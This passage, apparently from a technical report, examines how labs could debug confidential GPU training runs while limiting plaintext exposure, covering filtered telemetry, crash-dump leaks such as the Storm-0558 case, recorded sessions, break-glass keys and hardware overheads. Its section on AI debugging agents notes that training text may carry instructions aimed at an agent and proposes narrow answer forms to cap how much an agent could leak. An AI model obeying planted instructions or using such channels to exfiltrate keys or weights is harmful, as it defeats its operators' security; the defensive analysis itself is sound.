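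| Some GPUs at Meta skipped a collective because of a faulty condition | The suspect GPUs and a code for the place in the program | Which condition was wrong |
| ByteDance's embedding table slowly became corrupted | A high gradient norm after thousands of steps, and the verdict "model state or code" | When the corruption began and which operation caused it |
| A switch at Alibaba dropped large packets | Many GPUs marked "network fault" | Which switch, unless the host compared the reports with its own logs |
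| A CVM freezes | No report from one server | Whether the GPU, the driver or the operating system failed |

Restarting would help with the frozen CVM and might temporarily help with the network fault. For the other faults, a researcher would have to look inside.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Exporting the time that GPUs spend waiting for data would have pointed to SmolLM3's data loader, and it reveals little about the model. The policy could also export benchmark scores after each checkpoint, rounded to the nearest point. The team noticed the problem with the starting weights through such scores. But the lab would have to know about these gaps before the run began.

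Adding a signal later is slow. The filtering rules are part of the measured software, so changing them requires a new approval, perhaps with RAND's one-day wait, and a restart of every CVM. The lab could hold the change until the next failure, as ByteDance does, but the engineers would be without the signal until then.

A lab could avoid some of the delay by approving more signals than it needs and leaving most of them off. Engineers could then switch on the data-loading times, for example, without changing the image. The switches would have to allow only approved settings, and the lab would have to count every setting when calculating how much the policy could leak. It would also have to record who used each switch, because someone could send a message by turning signals on and off.

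Engineers needed source code and tensor values to explain the embedding fault, and even a generous policy would export neither. The encrypted logs would help only if the program had already recorded the relevant operations. A lab could run an OpGuard-style comparison inside the boundary and export the number of the first operation that differs, with a random code like those that hide call sites. The infrastructure engineer would then know which researcher to call, but the researcher would still have to read the source code.

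## When must someone see plaintext, and how can that access be limited?

Some faults get past every check and filtered log a lab prepared. Someone then has to look at memory, data or code in plaintext. The lab can still decide how much they see, where they see it and who must approve it first.

### Crash dumps and the Storm-0558 case

Besides weights, gradients and the current batch, a crash dump may contain credentials, such as a storage password or the key that encrypts the checkpoints, and a 32-byte key is easy to overlook in a 192-gigabyte file.

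The best-known warning about dumps comes from a hack of Microsoft. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, based in China, used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens. With these it read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 personal accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this account of the theft:

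1. The system that held the key crashed in April 2021 and saved a dump.
2. Dumps were supposed to leave out keys, but a race condition (an error that depends on timing) let this key in, and Microsoft's systems did not notice.
3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. A scan for credentials missed the key.
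4. Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself, because it had not kept them long enough, and called this the most probable explanation.

In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its account, saying that it had never found a dump containing the key and that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) adds that Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the group got the key. Microsoft had admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its account was inaccurate, four months before it corrected the account publicly.

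Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that key material left the secure environment through operational errors, and that the group reached it in the debugging environment. The case does not prove that a crash dump leaked the key, although people often cite it as proof. Microsoft now forbids staff to take dumps out of production. A training lab can adopt the same rule without waiting for proof, and should keep its access logs for years, since Microsoft lacked the logs to settle the question.

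### Removing secrets from dumps and bug reports

Software companies have long wanted safer crash reports. *Crashing Privacy* (2018), a study of leaked crash reports from a web browser, found more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses. *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003), an early remedy, modified the source code of C programs to keep sensitive data out of crash reports. Programmers had to mark the sensitive data by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

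*Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that keeps the parts of a crash report that debugging usually requires and overwrites the rest with zeros. It keeps pointers (values that give the address of something else in memory), the records that track memory allocation, and traces of attacks. On 13,390 crash reports, it removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from full dumps and 49.0% from minidumps, a smaller format. Call-stack analysis gave the same results before and after.

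Those percentages are shares of bytes, not of secrets, so a password could survive in the remaining 19.1%. Tensors contain no pointers, so a tool of this kind should erase nearly all tensor data except a few numbers that happen to look like addresses. A training lab could more simply leave tensors out of the dump, because its own program allocates them and has their addresses.

The data left after redaction would help explain a crash but not a wrong number. Meta's engineers identified a faulty server from 32 neighbouring weights that had jumped to absurd values, and redaction would have deleted those weights.

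Another approach sends the developer a different input that causes the same failure. Castro, Costa and Martin (2008), in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, replay the failed program and record every condition that the input had to meet to reach the error. A solver then finds a new input that meets the same conditions. If a fraction α of all inputs of that length would meet them, the report reveals at most

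−log₂ α bits

about the original. In their example, a web server crashes on a long web address, and the original request contains a credit card number. The conditions are that the request begins with "GET " and that none of the next 18 characters is a space or a line break. The four fixed characters account for 32 bits. Each of the others can still take 254 of 256 values, so together they reveal only 18 × log₂(256/254) ≈ 0.2 bits. The card number stays private.

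Castro and colleagues tested the method on five real errors in five programs. The error report for Microsoft Word revealed 0.2% of the bits in the document, and they could not recover any of the document's text from it.

In a training run, the method would suit a data loader that crashes on a certain kind of text. It is useless for most numerical faults, because a matrix multiplication runs the same code path whatever numbers it receives. Every batch therefore meets the conditions, but almost none reproduces the error. Castro and colleagues also warn that replay may fail when an error depends on the timing of several threads. ByteDance's embedding bug depended on timing in this way, because two parts of the code wrote to the same place at once.

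### What restricted access cost Anthropic

Few companies have described how privacy controls affected a real investigation. The clearest example is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), though it is about serving finished models, not training them.

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's model Claude. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

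Anthropic's internal rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. In its postmortem of three bugs, the company writes that these rules kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The evaluations were also noisy and missed the problem, and the bugs overlapped, so the complaints fitted no single cause. The postmortem doesn't estimate how many days the privacy rules or the other factors added to the investigation.

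The engineers could still read the code and use the weights, whereas a team in case (b) or (c) would have less access. Anthropic could also ask users to send in bad answers, and many did. In a training run, nobody can share a batch that way unless the data's owner agrees. In response to the stray characters, Anthropic added an automatic test for unexpected characters. A training team could use such a test too, because it can run without anyone reading the output.

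### Reproducing the fault outside the boundary

The safest way to investigate a fault is to reproduce it on an open cluster of ordinary machines outside the trust boundary. The lab runs its training program there with random weights and made-up text, and engineers can use every tool that CC mode blocks.

This works well when the fault depends on the shape of the computation. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe such a case at Amazon. A job on eight servers ran out of memory in its first backward pass when the longest rows of text had 4,914 tokens. The logs showed single requests for hundreds of gigabytes. A test on one server reproduced the error in about three minutes. The source code then showed that one operation requests

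(b·L) × (b·n) × 512 × 2 bytes

where b is the number of rows processed together, L the tokens per row and n the number of stored entries per row that the model can attend to. With b = 4 and n close to L, a row of 4,914 tokens needs about 396 GB, twice the memory of a B200. The formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. It contains no weights and no text, so made-up rows of the same length should produce the same failure.

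Random weights can hide other faults. In one framework, loading the open model gpt-oss-20b transposed one matrix in each of its 32 experts. The matrices are square, so no check of their dimensions failed. The only clue was that the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model with random weights starts with a high loss whether or not its matrices are transposed, so engineers would have to compare its gradients with those of an independent implementation to see the error.

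Small tests also miss faults that appear only with the full model or after many steps, such as memory pressure, timing problems in collectives and errors that build up between GPUs. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 21 of them first in runs of the complete model.

A lab can also send a reproduction of a bug to an outside vendor. Anthropic sent the compiler's engineers a short program that returned wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on a CPU. But the bug's behavior changed depending on the operations around it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic suspected that the bug affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

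This method doesn't require trusting anyone with the real weights or data, but people on the open cluster can read the code and see the architecture. In case (b), that could be more access than infrastructure engineers should have, in which case they would have to test the machines with a public model instead, as Alibaba does.

### Debug builds

A debug build is a version of the confidential software that allows logins and full logs. The lab's key server does not release the real keys to it. Engineers can run it on the same servers with the protections on, so it is better than an open cluster for debugging faults that the protections cause, such as a key rotation that stalls one GPU or a CVM that runs out of shared memory. An open cluster would not reproduce those faults.

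The debug build also can't reveal bugs that depend on real weights and data, and its extra logging changes the program's timing, so a bug like Anthropic's may not appear. The arrangement's safety depends on keeping the debug build off the key server's list of approved measurements. If an engineer adds it during an outage, everyone with a login can read the plaintext.

Intel TDX's debug mode does not disable measurement, contrary to what *Observability vs. Confidentiality* claims, and the key server has to check separately whether debug mode is on.

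Google keeps part of its Encrypted Zone open to inspection in production. Operators can use Google's restricted diagnostic service to profile the enforcer, which controls what leaves the TEE, but they cannot profile, dump or trace the sandboxed program that handles the data. A lab could similarly let its engineers debug telemetry and networking programs on the live run, provided that those programs hold no keys or tensors.

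### A recorded session inside the boundary

Some faults exist only in the state of the real run. A lab can then let one person look, under conditions that make copying hard. Published rules supply most of the pieces, including the two-person requirement in the SL5 draft and RAND's limits on output, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a training run. It could work as follows:

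1. The engineer names the fault, the saved state to examine and the tools needed. Two people from other teams approve the request.
2. The key server releases the keys to a special session image with its own approved measurement. The image admits only this engineer, for four hours.
3. The image loads the saved state on spare machines, so that the main run can restart.
4. The engineer gets a text terminal with no file transfer and a cap on total output.
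5. The image records every command and reply, and encrypts the recording for reviewers.
6. The lab replaces any key that the engineer could have seen.

RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would be tolerable here. A full terminal screen holds about 5,000 characters, so the engineer could read 80 screens an hour. At that rate, four hours would yield 1.6 megabytes, which is a negligible part of a large model but plenty for a description of a secret training method. Neither the cap nor the recording can stop someone from memorizing the method or photographing the screen.

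The method can expose any fault still present in the saved state, but not one that had already disappeared from memory. It is secure only if the engineer, the approvers and the engineer's computer can all be trusted. The computer is a bigger risk than it may seem. According to the Review Board, Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 by capturing and replaying the login token of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device. Requiring two approvals would stop a thief who has only one stolen login, but not one who controls the engineer's computer and waits for an approved session to begin.

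### AI agents that investigate inside

An AI agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own diagnostic commands, could read the plaintext instead of a person. It would work inside the trust boundary and send out only a short answer. Several teams now use agents to debug training, though without trying to hide plaintext from people.

*Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes an agent that debugs hung collectives by following a fixed workflow with a little direction from engineers. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* offers runbooks that coding agents can follow to read job logs, performance data and metrics. The agents in *SIGMA* (2025) compare metrics across machines, as Minder does, and write new detection rules as code.

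Amazon's system has the most detailed results. A coding agent chooses which checks to run, but fixed rules determine whether a result passes. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plans and confirms the problems. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of which raised no error, across 13 combinations of model and training framework. It traced 50 of the 61 to the responsible code.

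*No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pre-training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Agents noticed that two layers were distributing work very unevenly among their experts, although the average over all layers looked normal. They searched more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 hyperparameter fields, and traced the problem to a changed penalty term that interacted badly with the optimizer. An export policy that released only the average would have hidden this fault from anyone who could see only the exported data.

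Faults in the data required much more reading. When someone typed "deepseek", an early version of the model printed what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of configuration text. Agents wrote a detector for the pattern, searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data and found configuration files that the team had not cleaned properly. People decided what to investigate first and which fixes to apply. The team resolved five such problems in about a month. It believes this kind of diagnosis can otherwise take months, but it had no comparison run.

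Agents are still unreliable on unfamiliar faults. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test on bugs in distributed systems, they seldom abandoned their first idea, with a late recovery in only 21.0% of analysable runs. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines 5,000 agent investigations of microservice faults and finds that agents often name the right location without working out how the fault spread. At InfoQ, an Anthropic engineer answered "It's a no" to the question of whether Claude now fixes the company's own incidents.

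An engineer who only needs to remove a machine doesn't need a good explanation of the failure. Before a code change, someone would ordinarily check the agent's reasoning against the evidence, but in a confidential run they may not be allowed to see that evidence. Amazon's procedure, which reruns the failed job with one change and no debugging tools, could substitute for this check. If the failure disappears, the change has at least passed a test that requires no plaintext.

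The model behind the agent has to run inside the boundary too, or in an attested service that the lab has approved. The agent may also read training text that contains instructions aimed at it, and an agent with access to everything is the sort of insider that the SL5 draft warns about. A lab can limit the damage by replacing free text with a form. Suppose that the form allows:

- one of 100,000 GPU numbers (17 bits);
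- one of 5,000 source files (13 bits);
- a line number up to 10,000 (14 bits);
- one of 50 types of fault (6 bits).

Each answer then carries at most 50 bits, so sending a 256-bit key would take at least six answers. A single page of prose could carry the key many times over.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cluster with random weights and synthetic data | Faults of shape, memory and software versions | Faults that depend on real weights, real text or full scale | Everyone there who can read the code |
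| Debug build without production keys | Those, plus faults that the protections cause | Faults that depend on real weights or text, or that vanish under logging | Whoever controls the list of approved measurements |
| Recorded session | Anything still present in the saved state | Faults that left no trace there | The engineer, their computer and the approvers |
| AI agent with a filtered answer | Known types of fault, and some new ones | Faults where its first idea is wrong | The agent, its model and the answer filter |

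### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is emergency access beyond normal permissions, granted under recorded conditions. In NVIDIA's design for serving confidential models, this access lets the platform operator relaunch or replace a confidential virtual machine to restore service, but does not give the operator unencrypted keys or a login that bypasses the model owner's boundary. If the emergency repair changes a measured component, the key server stops releasing production keys until reviewers have approved and registered the new measurement.

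This rule causes little disruption when a CVM freezes during a training run. The host relaunches the machine, the measurement matches, the machine receives its keys, and the run resumes from its last checkpoint without anyone seeing plaintext. The rule is much more disruptive when the repair changes the training code. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose 2.4 million GPU-hours if it stood idle during RAND's 24-hour wait. A lab can reduce that risk by registering an older, working version of its software in advance. The list of such versions should be short, because each one keeps any security holes it had.

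NVIDIA's rule restores service without disclosing anything, whereas Google may require an emergency event before anyone reads Encrypted Zone's raw logs, which is a rule for disclosure. A training lab probably needs both kinds of rule, since restarting from a corrupted checkpoint achieves nothing and someone eventually has to find out what went wrong. Disclosure should require approval from more people than a restart does.

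In case (c), no single person should be able to start it. The lab can divide the emergency key into five shares, any three of which rebuild it, and give them to five people. Two dishonest holders could then do nothing. But at three in the morning, three of the five have to answer. If each can be reached with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that at least three respond is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

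so roughly one night in six the cluster would wait. Adding more holders raises the odds and gives a thief more people to target.

Labs may also relax these controls after a bad outage. The Review Board found that Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no alert for old keys, and in 2023 Storm-0558 used one from 2016. A lab that promises to replace its keys after every emergency session should automate the replacement and rehearse it on a test cluster.

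### Faults that still need plaintext

For several types of fault, no method that anyone has tested on a real training run keeps the plaintext from everybody:

- A new bug in the training code. OpGuard can point to the operation and an agent to the line, but a person still reads the source before changing it. In cases (b) and (c) this can be a researcher who already knows the code, so the weights and data can stay hidden.
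- Bad training text of an unforeseen type. Agents can search the data, but people chose the priorities and approved the fixes in *No Second Run*, with samples of the text available to them.
- A wrong number in a new architecture. Finding it requires a correct result to compare with, and a new design may have none. Amazon's check of individual training steps gives no verdict on the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because no independent implementation existed in the versions that Wen and colleagues tested.
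- A fault that appears only in the full run. Engineers cannot move it to an open cluster or a debug build, and by the time they have approval for a session, the memory that would explain it may be gone.
- A model that behaves oddly while its loss and benchmark scores look normal. Someone has to read its answers, as Anthropic's engineers wanted to.

In case (a), the lab's own engineers can examine all of these. In case (c), the lab has to either open an emergency session or go back to an older checkpoint and continue without an explanation.

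## Do operational demands or hardware limits explain why confidential training lags inference?

Several companies serve finished models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), but no lab appears to have announced that it pretrained a large model in one. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The debugging problems described so far could explain the gap. It could also be that the hardware can't yet connect enough protected GPUs at a reasonable speed, or that nobody is asking labs for the protection.

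### What runs in a TEE today

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential inference in production, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building their own versions. The adopters in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also protect finished models. Deepgram, which makes voice AI, and the security company Fortanix keep model weights and audio encrypted on customers' premises. Dell and SpaceXAI protect weights and company data on Blackwell GPUs.

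Confidential training also exists, but on a much smaller scale. Workshop Labs, a start-up, adapts open models to its customers' data through post-training, the shorter stage that follows pretraining. Tinfoil (2026), which rents out the protected machines, describes the product as a private system for both post-training and inference. Workshop Labs reports more than 50 runs on its training system, Silo, each on a single server. Phala, another confidential computing company, offers LoRA fine-tuning on H100 and H200 GPUs (*Private Training*).

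The other public examples are benchmarks. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) fine-tuned models of 31 and 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

| Who | Work inside the TEE | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google, Meta | Answering users' requests | In production |
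| Deepgram with Fortanix | Serving voice models on customers' premises | Named adopter |
| Dell with SpaceXAI | Protecting weights and company data in use | Named adopter |
| Tinfoil | Serving open models | In production, up to eight GPUs for one model |
| Workshop Labs | Post-training on customers' data | Over 50 runs, one server each |
| Phala | LoRA fine-tuning | On sale |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training benchmark | Eight GPUs |
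| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning benchmark | Eight GPUs |

Publicly reported confidential training has used at most eight GPUs, while the large runs described earlier used 10,000 or more. Labs rarely discuss their security, so one may be training confidentially without saying so.

### What encryption costs a training step

Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported the largest published slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They trained six models on four GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model, and found that protecting the traffic between GPUs made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, the largest language model they tested, a step took 41.6 times as long.

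Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own GPU programs, which encrypted and checked the data, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that let several GPUs train together inside one confidential virtual machine (CVM). The paper does not name the four GPUs they used. The team compared its emulation with a single real H100 in confidential computing (CC) mode, and the running times differed by up to 16% for image models and about 1.3% for language models. A single GPU exchanges no gradients, so this comparison did not test the traffic that caused the slowdown.

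That traffic came from the all-reduce that averages the gradients. The GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it, once to add them up and once to share the result. With n GPUs, each round takes n − 1 steps, and in every step a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. Lee and colleagues count

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and checking operations for k all-reduces. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Without protection, PyTorch benefits from sending many small pieces because it can exchange some of them while the GPU is still computing others. With software encryption, each piece adds its own delay.

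Sending larger pieces helped a great deal. When the team raised the typical size from 44 to 430 MB, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9 and the total cost of encryption by 90%. GPT-2-XL was still 3.03 times slower than without protection. (The paper's figures don't quite fit together here. It also reports that the larger pieces made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would leave it 5.7 times slower.)

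Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them in hardware, at a much lower cost. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean found that each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer with the protections on, and that large transfers kept 89% of their speed. Applied to GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, where each all-reduce takes six steps around the ring, this comes to about

142 × 6 × 15 µs ≈ 13 ms

per training step. Unprotected steps in the two-GPU tests by Lee and colleagues took 200 to 800 milliseconds, so the delay would add roughly 2% to 6%, plus a little for the slower transfers. The 8.68-fold figure therefore shows what happens when software has to do the encrypting, and is a poor guide to current chips.

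Two teams have since measured training on real protected hardware and got quite different results. Verma and Drean report lost throughput, while Asad and Grunseid report longer steps, so the table below converts all the figures to extra time per step. For example, a run that keeps 82% of its throughput takes 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as long.

| Test | GPUs | What the team trained | Extra time per step |
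|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same dense model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
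| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

The kind of job probably explains much of the difference. Some delays are the same however much the GPU computes. Starting one kernel took 7.4 microseconds on a B300 without protection and 26 with it, so a step that starts 1,000 kernels would lose about 19 milliseconds. That is negligible in the 14-second steps of the dense model that Asad and Grunseid trained, but it would be nearly 10% of a 200-millisecond step. LoRA changes few weights, so it does less computing per step, but it still has to start most of the same kernels.

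The two teams also used different training software, and Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once with protections on and once with them off. Pretraining has long, compute-heavy steps, so it should resemble the dense model more than the LoRA runs. A lab might expect steps on one Blackwell server to take 10% to 15% longer, or more if it trains with 8-bit numbers.

This may not be enough to put labs off, since companies have accepted larger losses for inference. Asad and Grunseid lost only 1% to 3% of throughput with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with the standard versions. Yin and Wang (2026) measured losses of 13% to 27% on Blackwell and attributed this to the connection between the CVM and the GPU, since the GPU's own arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed. But NVIDIA claims up to 98% of unprotected performance, and *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu,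 Yin and colleagues, 2024) found an overhead below 5% for most typical queries on the older Hopper chips.

An inference service can pass the cost of slower computation on to customers who want privacy, while a lab training a model has to absorb it. If steps take 13% longer, a lab with 100,000 GPUs needs about 13,000 more to keep the same pace. The extra GPUs are expensive, but unplanned interruptions and restarts can waste a comparable share of a large run.

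Confidential inference also became faster because many companies share the same software. During inference, the CPU copies each new token from the GPU, and under CC mode this small copy can delay the next step. NVIDIA's engineers moved the copy to a separate thread in two widely used serving programs, and everyone who runs those programs benefits. A frontier lab's training code is private, so the lab would have to find and fix its own bottlenecks, without the profilers that CC mode disables.

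Most of the people measuring these performance losses work for companies that would benefit from low figures. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, Yin and Zhu at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests the same business. NVIDIA makes the GPUs. The high losses that Verma and Drean published for training are more credible because they go against their employer's interest. Lee and colleagues are academics, but their result depends on emulation.

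### Training on more than one server

A CVM can include at most eight Blackwell GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. This is usually enough to serve a large model. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, and Tinfoil says the group Pour Demain tested a 744-billion-parameter model inside its enclaves. To handle more users, a service adds servers that each run their own copy of the model, and the copies don't have to exchange anything. A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs working on one model, so traffic between servers matters much more.

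Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Confidential computing mode blocks it, so a gradient has to travel from the GPU to its confidential virtual machine (CVM), across the network to another CVM, and from there to the other GPU, as Asad and Grunseid explain. The encrypted link between CPU and GPU carries about 10 GB per second, because roughly one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. Extra threads did not help, and with 16 the speed towards the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second.

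Nobody seems to have published a measurement of confidential training across servers, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a lab trains the 41-billion-parameter model on many eight-GPU servers, each with one copy of the model:

1. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 82 GB, or about 10 GB for each GPU in a server.
2. In a ring of many servers, each GPU sends almost twice its share, about 20 GB, and receives as much.
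3. With a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, which carries 50 GB per second, the exchange takes about 0.4 seconds.
4. Over the encrypted link it takes about 2 seconds, or 4 if sending and receiving have to share the same CPU core.

An unprotected step would take 13.95 + 0.4 ≈ 14.4 seconds, and a protected one between 15.8 + 2 = 17.8 and 15.8 + 4 = 19.8 seconds. The protected run would be about 24% to 38% slower, two to three times the penalty on one server. A slowdown of that size would discourage a lab but wouldn't make training impossible. The lab could reduce it by overlapping some of the exchange with computation. The slowdown would be much larger if the lab split each layer across servers, because activations would then have to cross the slow link many times in every step.

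The same restriction affects some large inference services. They process users' prompts on one group of servers and generate the answers on another, which requires fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder under CC mode but did not measure it.

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell still has to send data through bounce buffers. An alternative called TDISP lets the GPU read a CVM's memory directly over an encrypted connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it in one passage as available with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but write in another that it can be used "in the future". Both teams that benchmarked training in 2026 used driver 595.71.05 and found bounce buffers still in use. Asad and Grunseid write that the necessary support was not yet shipping on their system, and Verma and Drean were waiting for support in software such as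 the Linux kernel. So Blackwell chips can work without bounce buffers, but the machines available for testing in mid-2026 still used them. Restoring GPUDirect RDMA would also require a network card that supports TDISP.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation should raise the eight-GPU limit because its NVLink connections join the GPUs of a whole rack instead of a single server. Tinfoil (2026) writes that enclaves on Vera Rubin can span several servers, which it considers particularly relevant for training. These are probably servers in the same rack, since they share the NVLink connections. If a rack holds 72 GPUs, as NVIDIA's large Blackwell racks do, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still contain about 1,400 separate protected groups, which would have to exchange gradients through network cards. A lab planning a confidential run on Vera Rubin should ask NVIDIA whether those cards can join the trust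 boundary.

elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing as of an October 2025 workshop, so a lab training on them would have had no equivalent of CC mode to turn on. But missing support also prevents confidential inference on the same chips, so it can't explain why training lags behind inference.

Inference got a head start. By 2024, Zhu and colleagues could measure language models on a single protected Hopper GPU, but when Lee and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, there was still no public driver for protected multi-GPU runs. Confidential training that needs several GPUs could not begin until NVIDIA supported it, and that delay may explain some of the present gap.

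### Retries, code changes and Silo

A single server failure stops a synchronous training run. An inference service instead sends the affected requests to another copy of the model, and its operator can wipe the broken server without finding out what happened.

Inference services can also update their software without interrupting service. Tinfoil offers "blue-green" deployment, in which the operator starts the new version alongside the old one and then moves users to it. A training run has no second copy to move to, so every change to the measured code interrupts it.

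Frequent changes are not always a problem, however. In a post by Tinfoil, Rudolf Laine of Workshop Labs said Tinfoil's service makes the friction of deploying to TEEs "almost nonexistent" and lets Workshop Labs iterate quickly. Workshop Labs writes its own code and protects its customers' data, so customers only need to check which version is running. Tinfoil publishes the approved versions in a public log for that purpose. A frontier lab would want to keep its training code secret, so it could not use a public log in the same way.

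Experimental code can also run more slowly under CC mode. Serving software normally records a fixed sequence of kernels and starts it with a single command, which avoids most of the overhead of starting them one by one. In a test with the serving program vLLM, Verma and Drean found that turning off this recording added 25 to 35 percentage points of overhead. Researchers who study a model's internal values often have to run without it, because they change what the program does between kernels.

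Confidential computing companies have started to sell more convenient development tools. Tinfoil provides a debug mode in a separate enclave, and in November 2026 it announced Bunkers, a confidential environment for AI agents, experiments and interactive work. This suggests that some customers found locked-down machines hard to work with, although a product announcement is weak evidence of how many did.

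Silo is the best test so far of training without a login. Workshop Labs reports that nobody can open a shell on the machines during a run, and that the protections add less than 10% overhead. That is lower than any overhead in the table above, even though Workshop Labs uses Tinfoil's machines and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil. The model, training recipe and tuning may all differ, and larger models tend to have lower overhead. Verma and Drean mention working with Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, but their training table covers only Gemma and Llama.

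More than 50 completed runs show that a company can deliver keys and private data to a training job and complete it without anyone inspecting it. They also show that current hardware can support a useful confidential training product, but they provide little evidence about pretraining.

The runs were probably too small to meet many hardware faults. If each one took a day on eight GPUs, 50 runs would use

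50 × 24 × 8 = 9,600 GPU-hours.

Lablup's cluster had one unplanned interruption per 39,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the expected number of interruptions across all 50 runs combined is about 0.25, while a run on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted every four hours on average. Running Silo also never involves finding a missing GPU among thousands or a slow network link between servers.

A fixed recipe also avoids most of the difficult bugs. Workshop Labs starts from a finished open model and repeats a procedure it has already tested elsewhere. If a run goes wrong, the company can restart from the beginning and lose perhaps a day. A pretraining team trains a new architecture on new data at a scale where nobody has tested either, and may notice a bug only after a trillion tokens, as the SmolLM3 team did.

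### Who asks for protection?

Inference has outside customers who can demand confidential computing. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because a single customer asked for it. Anthropic says it wants confidential inference to protect its model weights from attackers and to prove that users' data stays private. NVIDIA also advertises the technology as protection during "active inference".

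A lab pretraining on public data has no user privacy to protect, but it still needs to protect the weights. An inference provider can show attestation reports to its customers. A lab that trains on its own machines is both operator and customer, so its reports prove something only to its own employees. The lab can still use confidential computing to guard against its staff or intruders, but it has to value that protection enough to pay for it.

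Labs that rent machines have a stronger reason to train confidentially. In November 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier lab with partnerships across Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to elsiejang1. Each of those hosts could in principle read an unprotected training run. A lab may still consider a contract and the host's reputation sufficient, especially if confidential training is 10% to 40% slower.

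The strongest evidence for the demand explanation is that companies have built confidential training where outside customers want it. Workshop Labs' customers want to send private data, and Phala advertises its fine-tuning service to companies that have to show a regulator how they trained a model. These customers use the same GPUs as everyone else and face the same restrictions on debugging, but they have a reason to ask for confidential training.

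### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict that confidential training would begin with something like Silo, which is small enough for one server, uses a fixed recipe and handles other people's data. Silo's existence therefore doesn't help us choose between them, though they differ on other points.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the public record fit? |
|---|---|---|
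| Hardware limits | Training that fits on one server becomes confidential about as readily as inference | Only partly: fine-tuning services exist, but far fewer than inference services |
| Hardware limits | Inference spread over several servers lags too | Unclear: harder in principle, with no published measurements |
| Operational demands | Fixed recipes become confidential before changing code | Yes |
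| Operational demands | Labs readily adopt protection that still lets their own engineers log in | No sign of it |
| Lack of demand | Training on customers' data becomes confidential before a lab's own pretraining | Yes |
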